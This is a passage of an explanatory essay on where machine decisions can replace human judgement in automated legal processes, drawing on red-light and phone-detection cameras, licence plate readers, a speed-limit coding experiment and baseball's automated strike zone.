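# Where machine decisions should replace human judgement in an automated legal process, and what checks they need

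## The three steps of an automated legal process

An automated legal process starts by detecting a possible breach of the law or assessing a claim, and ends in a legal consequence, with a machine carrying out at least one step. Traffic cameras are the most familiar example. A sensor registers a car crossing on red, a computer finds the owner's address from the number plate, and a fine arrives in the post. By 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive, 351 communities in the United States had adopted red-light cameras. Tax authorities, benefit offices and police forces run similar processes on other kinds of data.

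*Automation* (van Toorn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) defines automation in general as using technology to perform tasks "without human intervention". Few legal processes meet that definition from start to finish. People usually remain involved at some step, and what matters is which step and what they have the power to change.

The usual division into three steps dates from April 2012, when Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Dominic Larkin presented "Confronting Automated Law Enforcement" at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. Session notes by Blackman (2012), in *We Robot*, include the group's definition, with speed cameras as the example. The paper later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. The names of the steps varied at first. The abstract of a related DEF CON talk that July, *Life Inside a Skinner Box* (2012), refers to the incentives governments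 and companies have to "collect, process, and punish". A year later Hartzog (2013), in *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, described surveillance, analysis and enforcement in a feedback loop. The fullest statement of the model, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), calls the third step "action". Hartzog was then a law professor at Samford University in Alabama, and his three co-authors taught at the US Military Academy at West Point.

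Hartzog and colleagues define automated law enforcement as any computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that someone has committed or is about to commit a crime, and then responds, for example by warning the person or informing the police. They expect such systems to impose punishments too. Their model has three actors. The subject is the person under observation, who may or may not break the law. Enforcement agencies carry out the surveillance, analysis and enforcement. In some cases, the courts determine guilt and set punishment. Warnings and notices go back to the subject and the agency, forming a feedback loop.

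Surveillance covers every means of detecting a breach, including witness reports and police officers' own observations as well as cameras, radar guns and GPS trackers. It ends with a determination that a crime may have occurred, which is passed to the analysis step with all the evidence. Analysis begins with identifying the suspect, continues through the investigation, the decision whether to go to trial and the trial itself, and ends with a finding of guilt or innocence and, if the suspect is found guilty, a sentence. Action means carrying out the sentence or administrative measure, such as delivering a ticket, monitoring someone on probation, imprisoning an offender or, at the extreme, carrying out an execution.

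Towards the end of the article, the four authors ask where in the process "could or should automation trump human decision", and how far it can "go unchecked, if at all". They propose a conservation principle, under which automating one step should be offset by keeping or adding human involvement and cost at another. They say that where the human part should go depends entirely on context. This leaves most of the first question open, because a rule for keeping people somewhere in the process does not settle which of the machine's decisions ought to stand.

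### One red-light case, from sensor to fine

New York City has run red-light cameras since 1994, longer than any other American city. Its annual review of the programme (New York City, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single case. The legal basis is a state statute, *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with traffic-control indications* (New York State Senate).

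Suppose a car enters a monitored junction just after the light has turned red. Sensors in the roadway trigger a camera 50 to 100 feet behind the stop line, which takes a series of photographs showing the car, the junction and the signal in one frame. The system decides whether the crossing might be a breach, with no person involved. Its output is a flag, which marks a case as a possible breach before anyone has decided that it is one. Even the trigger can reflect someone's choice of policy. For example, Hartzog and colleagues mention that red-light systems often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

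After a check on picture quality, a technician in the city's Department of Transportation decides whether the photographs are adequate evidence of a violation. If any part of the car had entered the junction before the light turned red, no notice goes out. The camera contractor, Verra Mobility, has no say in the decision and earns a flat rate with no share of the fines, according to Government Fleet's *NYC Picks Vendor to Run Automated Traffic Enforcement Network*.

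The registration records then provide the name and address linked to the number plate, and the city posts the registered owner a notice of liability with three photographs: the car at the stop line on red, the car beyond the crosswalk with the light still red, and an enlargement of the plate. The owner can pay $50 or ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Under the statute, an owner who does neither in time has admitted liability, and a default judgment can follow.

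In 2023 the cameras recorded 1,448,987 events and the city issued 704,684 notices, a little under half as many. The difference can't be read as the cameras' error rate, because the city does not break down why the other events dropped out. The ratio of notices to events also fell from 87% in 2016 to 51% in 2017 while the number of notices barely moved, which suggests a change in what counted as an event. Owners contested 3.7% of the notices from 2022. By the time the city compiled its report, judges had decided 16,447 of those cases and dismissed the notice in 2,189, or 13%. For the other 96% of notices, the technician was probably the last official to consider whether there had been a violation.

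Hartzog and colleagues use the red-light camera as their example of a process that can run from start to finish without people. The camera triggers, software looks up the plate, and a printer produces the ticket. In New York's programme, however, a city employee determines whether a violation took place after machines detect it.

### The four decisions inside analysis

Of the three steps, analysis involves by far the most decisions: who is responsible, what happened, whether the rule applies, and what the consequence should be. An agency can automate any one of these and leave the rest to people. The New York State Senate's text of the red-light statute deals with each one separately.

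A camera pointed at the back of a car cannot easily show who was driving, and the statute requires the city to avoid, as far as practicable, photographs that identify the driver. The law instead makes the owner liable and presumes that whoever was driving had the owner's consent. Ownership is easier to establish than who drove, because it can be looked up in a database. A rental company can shift the liability to its customer by sending in the rental details, generally within 37 days of learning of the violation, and an owner who was not driving can sue the driver to recover the money.

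The technician determines what happened, and the technician's sworn certificate is prima facie evidence, which means it proves the facts unless the owner rebuts it. Whether the rule applies depends on things that a photograph may well not show. The owner has a defence if the police already had the car listed as stolen or if the traffic signal was malfunctioning, but the owner has to raise it. The legislature fixed most of the consequence in advance. The penalty cannot exceed $50, plus up to $25 for failing to respond, and it does not go on the driver's record or affect insurance. Judges have some discretion at the hearing, where they can find an owner guilty but reduce the amount.

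So a single notice combines a database lookup, a human judgement about photographs, defences that count only if the owner raises them, and a penalty that a legislature set years earlier. The city could hand the photographs to image-recognition software and leave the other three parts as they are. Before any machine was involved, the legislature made the case easy to automate by changing the questions to be decided. As a result, some people pay for violations they did not commit. That may be tolerable when the fine is $50 and there is no criminal record, but few people would accept a presumption that the owner was responsible if the penalty were prison.

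Welfare, tax and entitlement decisions follow the same three steps. A benefits agency might compare payroll records with what claimants have reported and flag the mismatches. It must then establish that both records belong to the same person, what she earned and when, whether those earnings count under the benefit rules, and how much she has to repay. The action is to send the demand or deduct the money from her next payment. A tax authority that checks returns against employers' reports follows the same steps. An application for a benefit differs because the process starts with a claim rather than a suspicion, and a mistake at the end can leave someone without money the law entitles them to.

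### Levels of automation

Engineers had a way to describe partial automation before lawyers took up the subject. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. The framework divides the work of operators such as air traffic controllers into four functions, which correspond only roughly to the legal steps.

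| Function | Legal step | In a New York red-light case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Surveillance | Sensors trigger the camera |
| Analysing information | Surveillance, then analysis | A technician examines the car, signal and plate in the photographs |
| Choosing what to do | Analysis | The technician decides whether a notice should go out |
| Carrying it out | Action | The city posts the notice to the owner |

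The engineering model separates interpreting the data from choosing a response, while the legal model puts most of both into its analysis step. The separation is useful for law because letting software read a number plate is very different from letting it decide to fine someone.

Each function can also be automated to a different level. Parasuraman and colleagues rate the choice of action on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. New York's technician works at about level 5, since nothing happens without approval. For the owner,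 the process feels more like level 6, because the penalty will stand unless the owner objects before a deadline. The scale can't show this difference because it assumes only one human, the operator. A legal process has at least two, the official who approves and the subject who pays, and a system can leave one with plenty of control and the other with hardly any.

Hartzog and colleagues also propose levels of automation for law enforcement, modelled on the six levels (0 to 5) that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. They suggest asking whether people conduct the surveillance, process the data or review the decisions, whether any of this happens at machine speed, and whether a person is physically present at the scene, but they do not define the levels. *Unblinking Eyes*, a paper on the ethics of automating CCTV, compares manual, partly automated and fully automated systems on how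 much footage they can process, how prone they are to prejudice and how often they err. It favours partly automated systems, in which a human operator works with some automation, and argues that full automation is not necessarily better than manual surveillance even on those measures.

### Why automating one step presses on the next

The model doesn't require an agency that has automated surveillance to automate analysis as well, but in practice the first encourages the second. A camera that records continuously produces far more material than a patrol officer does, at a much lower cost per case. Hartzog and colleagues ask whoever is buying the system whether, if surveillance data grows dramatically, software should do the analysis in order to keep up. They then ask whether penalties should also be automatic if the software finds many more violations than before, since the alternative is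 an agency that knows about offences and ignores them. Andrejevic, in *Automated Media*, calls this progression from automated collection to automated processing to automated decisions a "cascading logic".

Police control rooms show the first step of the process. American cities have set up real-time crime centers, which combine surveillance cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes video analytics, software that interprets the footage, as the core of these centers. Relying on such software seems unavoidable, because there are too many feeds for the staff to watch.

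New York's traffic programme may soon face the same pressure. The city had cameras at no more than 150 junctions until the state raised the limit, and in January NYC DOT (2026) announced that it would reach 600 by the end of the year. The old network produced nearly 4,000 events a day in 2023. If the new junctions are as busy as the old ones, technicians will have about 16,000 to review each day. The city could hire more technicians, give each photograph less time, or let software clear the obvious cases. It can afford to keep people looking at the photographs. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Department of Transportation's staff accounted for about $1.3 million of the programme's $15.3 million in expenses, while revenue was $35.7 million. An agency that recovers small debts, or earns nothing from its decisions, might find that harder.

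Automating one step also affects the people who carry out the others. Automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues put it. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) gives an example from Chicago, where introducing acoustic gunshot detection changed how the police behaved. She argues that critics of police technology, even those who want to ban facial recognition, concentrate on the technology and miss this effect. An agency that automates only the first step can therefore change the later ones without realising it, because the officer who acts on an alert is no longer doing quite the same job.

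### Prior review and later review

A person can review a machine's decision before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards, through an appeal or an audit (later review). In New York, the technician's inspection is prior review, because no notice exists until it is over. The hearing is later review, because the notice has already gone out and the owner owes the fine unless a judge dismisses the notice. In the courtroom process that Hartzog and colleagues describe, the trial comes before the sentence, whereas a camera fine comes before any hearing, and most cases never get one.

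The same paper recommends placing a human check after whichever step is automated. If machines do the surveillance, people should review the data, or at least the part that the machines flag. If the analysis is automated, a person should review the decision, and if the action is automated, there should be an appeals process that involves a human. Both review and appeal depend on the reviewer having the power to override the machine's decision.

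Prior review covers every flagged case, so the agency's workload grows with the number of flags. Later review by appeal happens only when somebody objects, and that person has to open the letter, understand it, find the evidence and meet the deadline. The number of appeals is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a system works. New York's owners contested fewer than one notice in 25, which could mean that nearly all the notices were right, or that many owners didn't think $50 was worth a hearing.

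## Surveillance: what a machine's flag establishes

A flag establishes only that recorded data fitted a pattern or matched an entry on a list. Suspicion is a person's judgement that the facts point towards an offence, and in the United States the police generally need "reasonable suspicion" to stop a driver. A finding establishes that a breach happened and who is responsible, and a penalty should require one. New York's roadway sensors produce only flags, while the technician who examines the red-light photographs makes something close to a finding.

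How much weight a flag deserves depends on how good the machine is and also on how many people are committing the offence, which is easier to overlook.

### Base rates

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 driver in 1,000 is holding a phone. A detector catches 95% of these drivers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 drivers, 100 are offending, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 who are doing nothing wrong. That makes 1,094 flags, of which only 95, or about 9%, are right. The general formula is:

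share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of drivers who are offending (the base rate), s is the share of offenders the detector catches, and f is the share of other drivers it wrongly flags. If 1 driver in 10 were holding a phone, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In the original example, the detector classifies 99% of all drivers correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate even though 91% of its flags are wrong.

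Even an imperfect second check helps a great deal. Suppose a person looks at all 1,094 photographs, confirms every real offence and mistakenly confirms 5% of the false positives. About 50 false positives remain, and roughly two-thirds of the confirmed cases are real offences.

Plate readers show the same effect in practice. These cameras photograph passing cars, convert the number plates to text and compare them with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. Police in Roseville, California, analysed 1,427 alerts from cameras made by Flock Safety, a large American supplier, and found that 71% came from misread plates (Carscoops, 2026). According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, Flock has at various times claimed accuracy of 93% to 99%. Both figures could be correct if Flock's refers to all the plates its cameras read, because hardly any passing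 cars are wanted and even occasional misreadings can therefore produce more false matches than real ones.

### From photograph to fine in Queensland and Victoria

Since 2021, Queensland has used cameras to detect drivers who hold phones or don't wear seatbelts properly. Image-recognition software flags possible offences, the camera vendor's staff review them, and the Queensland Revenue Office decides whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the 2024 numbers for each stage.

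| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The first figure counts assessments rather than vehicles, since the software can assess one photograph for both offences. The last includes fines that the office later withdrew. Even with those included, only about 1 flag in 24 led to a fine. The software's job is to discard photographs that are unlikely to show an offence, so this low rate doesn't mean that it is failing. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of vendor reviews allows people to check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. Setting a detector to flag doubtful cases takes more of reviewers' time, but the detector misses fewer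 offenders.

The software crops images to hide irrelevant details before the vendor's staff see them, and two people at the Revenue Office review every potential offence before anyone is fined. The transport department checks weekly that the results agree with human assessments, and it meets the vendor every quarter. Drivers can contest a fine in court. However, the auditors found that the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires, so it could not know whether it had identified all the risks.

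The state has also been reluctant to publish error rates. In February 2025, a member of parliament asked for the software's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of fines that drivers had successfully contested. The minister's reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains none of these figures and refers the matter to the Treasurer.

Victoria runs a similar programme with the contractor Jenoptik. Between July 2023 and September 2025, its cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software passed 147 images to human reviewers, the reviewers sent 7 to the police, and the police issued 6 fines, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). About 4% of flags therefore ended in a fine, almost the same proportion as in Queensland.

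In Jenoptik's review, one employee makes an initial check, a team leader confirms that the camera was in the right place, and two more employees then examine the image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides or passes the image to the police. Reviewers can reject an image if they aren't sure what it shows, for example when the object in a driver's hand might be a wallet. The auditors concluded that this process worked as intended and reduced the risk of wrongful fines.

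Unlike New York's contractor, the contractors in both states discard the great majority of flags, and public officials agree with most of what is left. The Australian arrangement seems defensible as long as the contractor can only drop cases and officials still examine each remaining case before issuing a fine. It also requires the government to know how well the contractor is performing. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office found that the justice department relied on unverified data from Jenoptik for some performance measures. The department also lacked records showing which version of the software was running between March 2024 and December 2025.

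A large number of correct flags does not show that a programme is achieving its purpose. Victoria's cameras produced 188,493 fines, but the department had no baseline data on crashes caused by phones or missing seatbelts, so it could not tell whether the cameras had prevented any such crashes.

### The cases the machine drops

The Victorian software deletes any image in which it finds no offence, so human reviewers see only the images it flags. For most photographs, then, the machine already makes the final decision, which is to take no action.

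This is usually harmless. In the phone example above, the detector drops 98,906 drivers, only five of whom are offenders. Those five escape a fine, and dropping them is unlikely to leave anyone else worse off. Paying people to look through nearly 99,000 photographs to find them would make little sense.

A missed flag can harm someone who is relying on the machine, such as the owner of a stolen car. Jalopnik notes that Roseville's cameras also failed to alert the police to wanted vehicles linked to real crimes. A machine's decision to refuse a benefit can harm the applicant too, and it deserves at least as much review as a camera's flag.

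Misses can also make enforcement unequal. Suppose two groups of 100,000 drivers each include 100 offenders. The detector catches 95 offenders in the first group but only 60 in the second, perhaps because the second group drives vehicles whose cabins are harder to photograph. The first group would receive about 58% more fines for the same behaviour. Human reviewers could confirm every fine correctly and never notice the disparity, because they don't see the photographs of offenders the detector missed.

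An agency can look for the problem by sampling the photographs that the software rejects, but the sample has to be large. In this example, 10,000 rejected photographs from the second group would contain about four missed offenders, and 10,000 from the first would probably contain one or none. A few hundred from each group would be too small a sample to reveal the problem. It may be cheaper to drive test vehicles past the cameras with volunteers holding phones.

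Sampling also conflicts with privacy, because it means keeping pictures of people who probably did nothing wrong. Victoria's regulations require images that the software rejects to be deleted within 24 hours, but allow the department and Jenoptik to keep images for up to six months for monitoring. The department exceeded that limit for some images while checking the software's accuracy. Its procedures also allowed it to keep images indefinitely to improve the software, which the regulations do not permit. A reasonable compromise is to delete nearly everything quickly and keep a random sample for a fixed period.

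Where an agency puts its cameras can matter more than what the software misses, since a street without a camera produces no flags. Victoria Police said 90% of the sites it recommended had a history of relevant collisions, but 15 of the 33 sites the auditors sampled had no accident records in the rostering system. The ACLU of Washington (2022), a civil liberties group, says data showed that police in Oakland, California, deployed plate readers disproportionately in low-income communities and communities of colour. Watching one area more closely than another can make it look more lawless even when offending rates are the same.

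### Denise Green's stop

On the night of 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old woman with no criminal record, drove past a San Francisco police car with a licence plate reader. The reader recorded the plate of her burgundy Lexus, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a wanted vehicle. Judge Sessions describes what happened next in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

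The reader's photograph was too blurred to read, and the officers in the camera car couldn't see the plate directly. They already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to other officers and asked a dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and said it belonged to a grey GMC truck. A sergeant nearby saw the Lexus and noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched. He followed it and stopped behind it at a red light, but did not read the whole plate.

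When other officers arrived, the sergeant pulled Green over. At least four officers pointed guns at her, and the sergeant handcuffed her while she knelt. Officers searched her and the car before the sergeant ran the full plate and discovered the mistake. Green says the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, while the defendants say it was much shorter.

San Francisco trained its officers to verify a hit in two steps, first comparing the number with the plate on the car and then confirming that the number was wanted. Only the second step took place, and it could not have caught this error because the dispatcher was checking the number the machine had supplied. Each person who passed the number on may have made it seem more reliable, though no one had compared all of it with the car. The description of the truck should have raised doubts, but the defendants argued that a mismatch could suggest stolen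 plates.

The city did not dispute that an unconfirmed hit alone does not establish reasonable suspicion. The parties disputed whether the sergeant could reasonably assume that the officers in the camera car had checked the plate. No department policy specified who should check it. The sergeant admitted that he would have had no reasonable suspicion if he had read the full plate. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the officers had violated Green's rights.

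Even a verified flag does not determine how the police should act on it. In the later case *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles*, the Ninth Circuit held that reason to believe a car is stolen does not by itself justify such tactics. The San Francisco Police Department's *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops* explains that officers also need a reason to think the occupants are armed or otherwise dangerous.

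Comparing the plate with the number would not have helped in another group of cases, where the plate matched but the car was not stolen. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of automated license plate reader (ALPR) use in 2025, when the cameras made 210.6 million plate reads. Alerts from the in-car cameras led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles, but in 161 other cases, about one for every two recoveries, officers confirmed the match and then found that the car was not stolen.

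Many of these plates had stayed on a hot list after the police recovered the car, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, so the driver could be the owner who had reported the theft. The headline may overstate the number of stops, because the inspector general counted alerts and found that the department did not fully or accurately record how officers responded. Still, a machine can read a plate correctly and produce a false positive because someone failed to update the list.

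### Does collection do harm before anyone looks?

A plate reader records every car that passes, although the police are looking for almost none of them. Some defend such mass collection by arguing that a stored record does no harm until a person reads it. James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, made a version of this argument in 2013, after leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.

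In an NBC interview transcribed by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Clapper compared the world's electronic communications to a huge library. Analysts needed a "library card", meaning training and certification, and a court's permission to open an American's book. He used "collection" to mean taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He said that the agency couldn't read everyone's emails even if it wanted to, and that it faced strict limits on how long it could keep data. When the interviewer asked why it needed every telephone number, he answered that analysts had to be inside the library to pick out what they needed.

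The argument has some force. A driver in Victoria loses very little privacy if software checks a photograph for a phone and deletes it the same day. Nobody in Los Angeles could look through 210 million plate reads. If surveillance harms people only when someone learns about them or acts on the information, most of these records are harmless.

The EFF, a digital rights group, objected to Clapper's definition, replying that a book becomes part of a library's collection when the library adds it. A deeper problem is that software can do the reading. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that video analytics is an active search because the software compares everything in view with patterns it has already learned. A plate reader likewise checks every car against the hot list before any officer is involved, and the result can bring out armed police, as it did in Green's case. Clapper's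 interviewer mentioned a similar mistake, also from 2009, in which one wrong digit led the government to listen to an innocent person's calls.

People with access to licence plate reader records may also search them for their own purposes. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents, including errors as well as misuse. In one, an officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. The institute is suing two cities over their cameras, and many of its entries are allegations, so the list can't show how common misuse is. An audit in Pasadena, California, found no misuse, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). Even rare misuse matters, though, because someone with a single account can look up where anyone has driven.

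Collecting data can cause harm even if no one ever searches it, because people who know that the government is collecting information may change what they do. The ACLU of Washington cites a lawsuit over a US requirement that visa applicants list their social media accounts. The requirement led many foreign filmmakers to stop discussing politics or promoting their work online. This chilling effect depends on what people think might happen to the data, so a secret promise not to look would not prevent it. The example concerns speech, and it is less clear how much plate readers change where people drive.

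Data collected for one purpose can later be used for another. The Institute for Justice describes a Texas deputy who searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had an abortion. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco police audit found that federal and out-of-state agencies had improperly searched the city's plate data. The police chief said that none of the searches referred to immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, California Insider reports in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*. But the department was sharing its data with 319 agencies in California, so it depended on how other agencies used their access. *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* (Smy) reports that the state plans to buy cameras that combine seatbelt detection with number plate recognition. Such a system could be used for purposes well beyond road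 safety.

Clapper relied on court supervision and deletion to answer worries of this kind. His argument is therefore only as good as those safeguards, so a government that collects data on everyone has a strong reason to make them work.

### Limits on collection, searches and stops

The most reliable safeguard is to collect less. A red-light camera that takes photographs only when a car crosses on red leaves no record of other drivers for anyone to misuse. If a system has to photograph everyone, a short retention period limits how much of a person's past a search can reveal.

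Retention limits have to cover contractors and backups too. Jenoptik's archiving system kept images from Victoria for seven years, despite the six-month maximum, until the audit led the company to change the system in February 2026. In Los Angeles, a 2023 agreement allowed Flock to use recordings and data from its service for any purpose. The police also used Flock's software to search data from another company's in-car cameras, and the inspector general found no written agreement on how Flock should protect that data.

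Searching stored data needs separate authorisation, because permission to check cars against a hot list does not cover reconstructing a person's movements. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* requires an audit trail that records the time of each search, the plate and the specific purpose, including the type of offence. In practice, officers can run searches without giving a useful reason. WVTF (2026) reports that police in Norfolk searched for a car's plate nearly 900 times after its driver injured an officer in July 2025. They had an obvious reason, but their entries included "123" and "NPD". The Institute for Justice found that another Norfolk officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la".

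In *The Digital Panopticon*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Fox (2026) objects that audit logs record violations only after they happen. Logs alone don't prevent misuse, but if somebody checks them, the prospect of getting caught could deter some people. In Pinellas County, Florida, it was reporters who noticed unusual patterns in the audit data, which led to a deputy's arrest over about 300 searches for a woman. Los Angeles policy requires periodic audits of access, but the department's Audit Division had issued only one report, in 2022. Requiring a valid case number before a search runs would prevent some misuse and give auditors something to compare with the stated reason.

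Before a stop, an officer should compare the whole plate with the number in the alert and check that the vehicle fits the description. The department has to decide which officer is responsible for this. Virginia General Assembly's *HB775* (2025), a bill on plate readers, included wording that a match alone would not be reasonable suspicion and that officers would have to attempt a visual check. To catch outdated entries, someone has to ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still missing. That may be impossible during a pursuit, but the sergeant behind Green's Lexus had time to wait for other officers.

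Departments should also record what each flag led to, including the false ones. Without those records, they can't calculate what share of their flags are right or tell an officer how much to trust the next one.

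## Discretion: which legal judgements can be handed to a machine

Once a person has confirmed a flag, someone still has to decide its legal consequences. That takes several kinds of judgement, which people loosely call discretion. In the strict sense, discretion is legal authority to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. For example, a police officer who stops a speeding driver can lawfully write a ticket or give a warning.

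Fact-finding and interpretation differ from discretion because the decision-maker is looking for a right answer. Whether a car was travelling at 63 miles per hour doesn't depend on what the officer would prefer. Interpretation means working out what the words of a law mean. Lawyers may argue for years about whether an electric scooter is a "vehicle", but once a court has settled the question, the answer applies to everyone. Someone must then apply the law to the facts, which can be trivial or very hard.

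| Judgement | In a speeding case | In a claim for unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | How fast was the car going? | How many jobs did she apply for? |
| Interpreting the law | Is a minute of speeding one offence or several? | Does unpaid work count as work? |
| Applying the law to the facts | Is 63 more than the limit? | Were 12 applications "reasonable efforts"? |
| Exercising discretion | Ticket or warning? | Should the office waive the penalty this time? |

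An agency can, in principle, check a machine's answers to the first three questions, because those answers can be wrong. Discretion is harder to check, because two officials can treat the same case differently without either making a mistake.

### Rules and standards

How hard a law is to apply depends largely on its wording. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule. The legislature has decided in advance what counts as too fast, and anyone with a speedometer can apply it. A requirement to make "reasonable efforts" to find work is a standard. Someone has to decide how much effort is enough after learning the claimant's circumstances, such as her health and which local employers are hiring.

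Rules are easy to apply and let people know in advance what is legal, but they fit some cases badly. Under a speed limit of 55, a driver doing 57 on a clear, empty road breaks the law, while one doing 54 in thick fog does not. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, can produce sensible results in both cases, but drivers know less beforehand about what is allowed. Montana used this standard in the 1990s, until the state's supreme court struck it down because it gave drivers too little notice of what was illegal. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, which uses the Montana example, predicts that computing will lead to "computable standards and dynamic rules". A speed limit that changes with the weather would be a dynamic rule.

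The usual advice has been to have machines apply rules and leave standards to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for making law usable by AI agents, cites Australian commentators who think that programmers can easily encode a law only if it is prescriptive, that is, if it spells out exactly what it requires. They think a person has to decide where a law calls for judgement. But even prescriptive rules are harder to encode than they look.

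### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013, the four academics behind the three-step model presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in turning a traffic law into software. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that would count speed limit violations on a single hour-long commute and issue mock tickets (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*). The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and a second dataset gave the speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the task (Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013).

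The groups received different instructions. One had to implement "the letter of the law". Another had to follow the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains as tolerating minor infractions. A third worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed and the professors also explained aloud.

The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, which came to more than 500 tickets for a single trip. Hartzog and colleagues point out that the route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none. Students who had followed the letter of the law were especially likely to find that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

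Every programmer had the same speeds and the same limits, so the spread came from questions that had never needed answering under traffic law, not from disagreement about the facts. Suppose a car records its speed once a second and the driver does 57 in a 55 zone for two minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 120 tickets. A program that treats an unbroken run of readings as one offence issues a single ticket, or two if the driver slows to 55 for a moment halfway through. A program that allows a tolerance of 5 miles per hour issues none.

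An officer with a radar gun rarely meets the first problem, because the gun measures a passing car only once. Officers deal with the second by ignoring slight speeding, usually up to 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit, according to Ars Technica. Some tolerance is reasonable. According to Practical Ethics, the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even when the driver had set the cruise control to it.

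Most of these choices don't require anyone to consider the individual driver. Whether two minutes of speeding is one offence or 120 is a question of interpretation, and the size of the tolerance is a matter of policy. A public authority can settle both once, for everybody. The danger is that a programmer will settle them without anyone noticing. Robohub reports that when the researchers presented the experiment at a conference, they warned against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules. They suggested that a committee should set standards for automated enforcement and that the code should be open to examination. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, said that tax software such as TurboTax already contains many legal judgements that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

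All but one of the students said they would not want to drive on roads policed by the programs they had written, and the other student wanted a back door for herself.

Encoding a statute still involves interpretive choices when lawyers take part. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2022) asked experts in law and computer science, some alone and some in teams, to build a tool that would tell laypeople whether a statute applied to their case. In the preliminary results, both kinds of expert varied considerably in how they understood and encoded the law.

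The speeding experiment included no police officers, so it doesn't show whether programs vary more than officers do. A state would also adopt only one of the 52 programs, which would treat every driver the same way. This makes the choice of who picks the program even more important, because the same speed limit could lead to no tickets or 500, depending on the program.

### Baseball's automated strike zone

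The designers of an enforcement system may also depart from the written rule on purpose. Major League Baseball, the top professional league in North America, has done so with a machine that judges pitches. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. The rulebook defines the box by the batter's body, from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers.

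In its 2025 major-league trials, baseball's Automated Ball-Strike System enforced a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook. The system uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with a top and bottom based on the batter's height, while the rulebook's zone is three-dimensional and depends on how the batter stands. The league experimented for seven years before using the system in every regular-season game in 2026. Yet few rules look better suited to a machine, and John Roberts, now the US chief justice, chose calling balls and strikes as his image of impartial judging at his Senate confirmation hearing.

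Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, interviewed seven league executives and 11 fans to find out how this happened. Part of the explanation is that umpires had never enforced exactly the strike zone defined in the rulebook. The rulebook also makes the umpire's judgement final, and in practice the rule had always been a mixture of the written zone and that judgement. The league also had to consider what the cameras could measure, its own economic interests, the stability of the game and how players would adapt their tactics.

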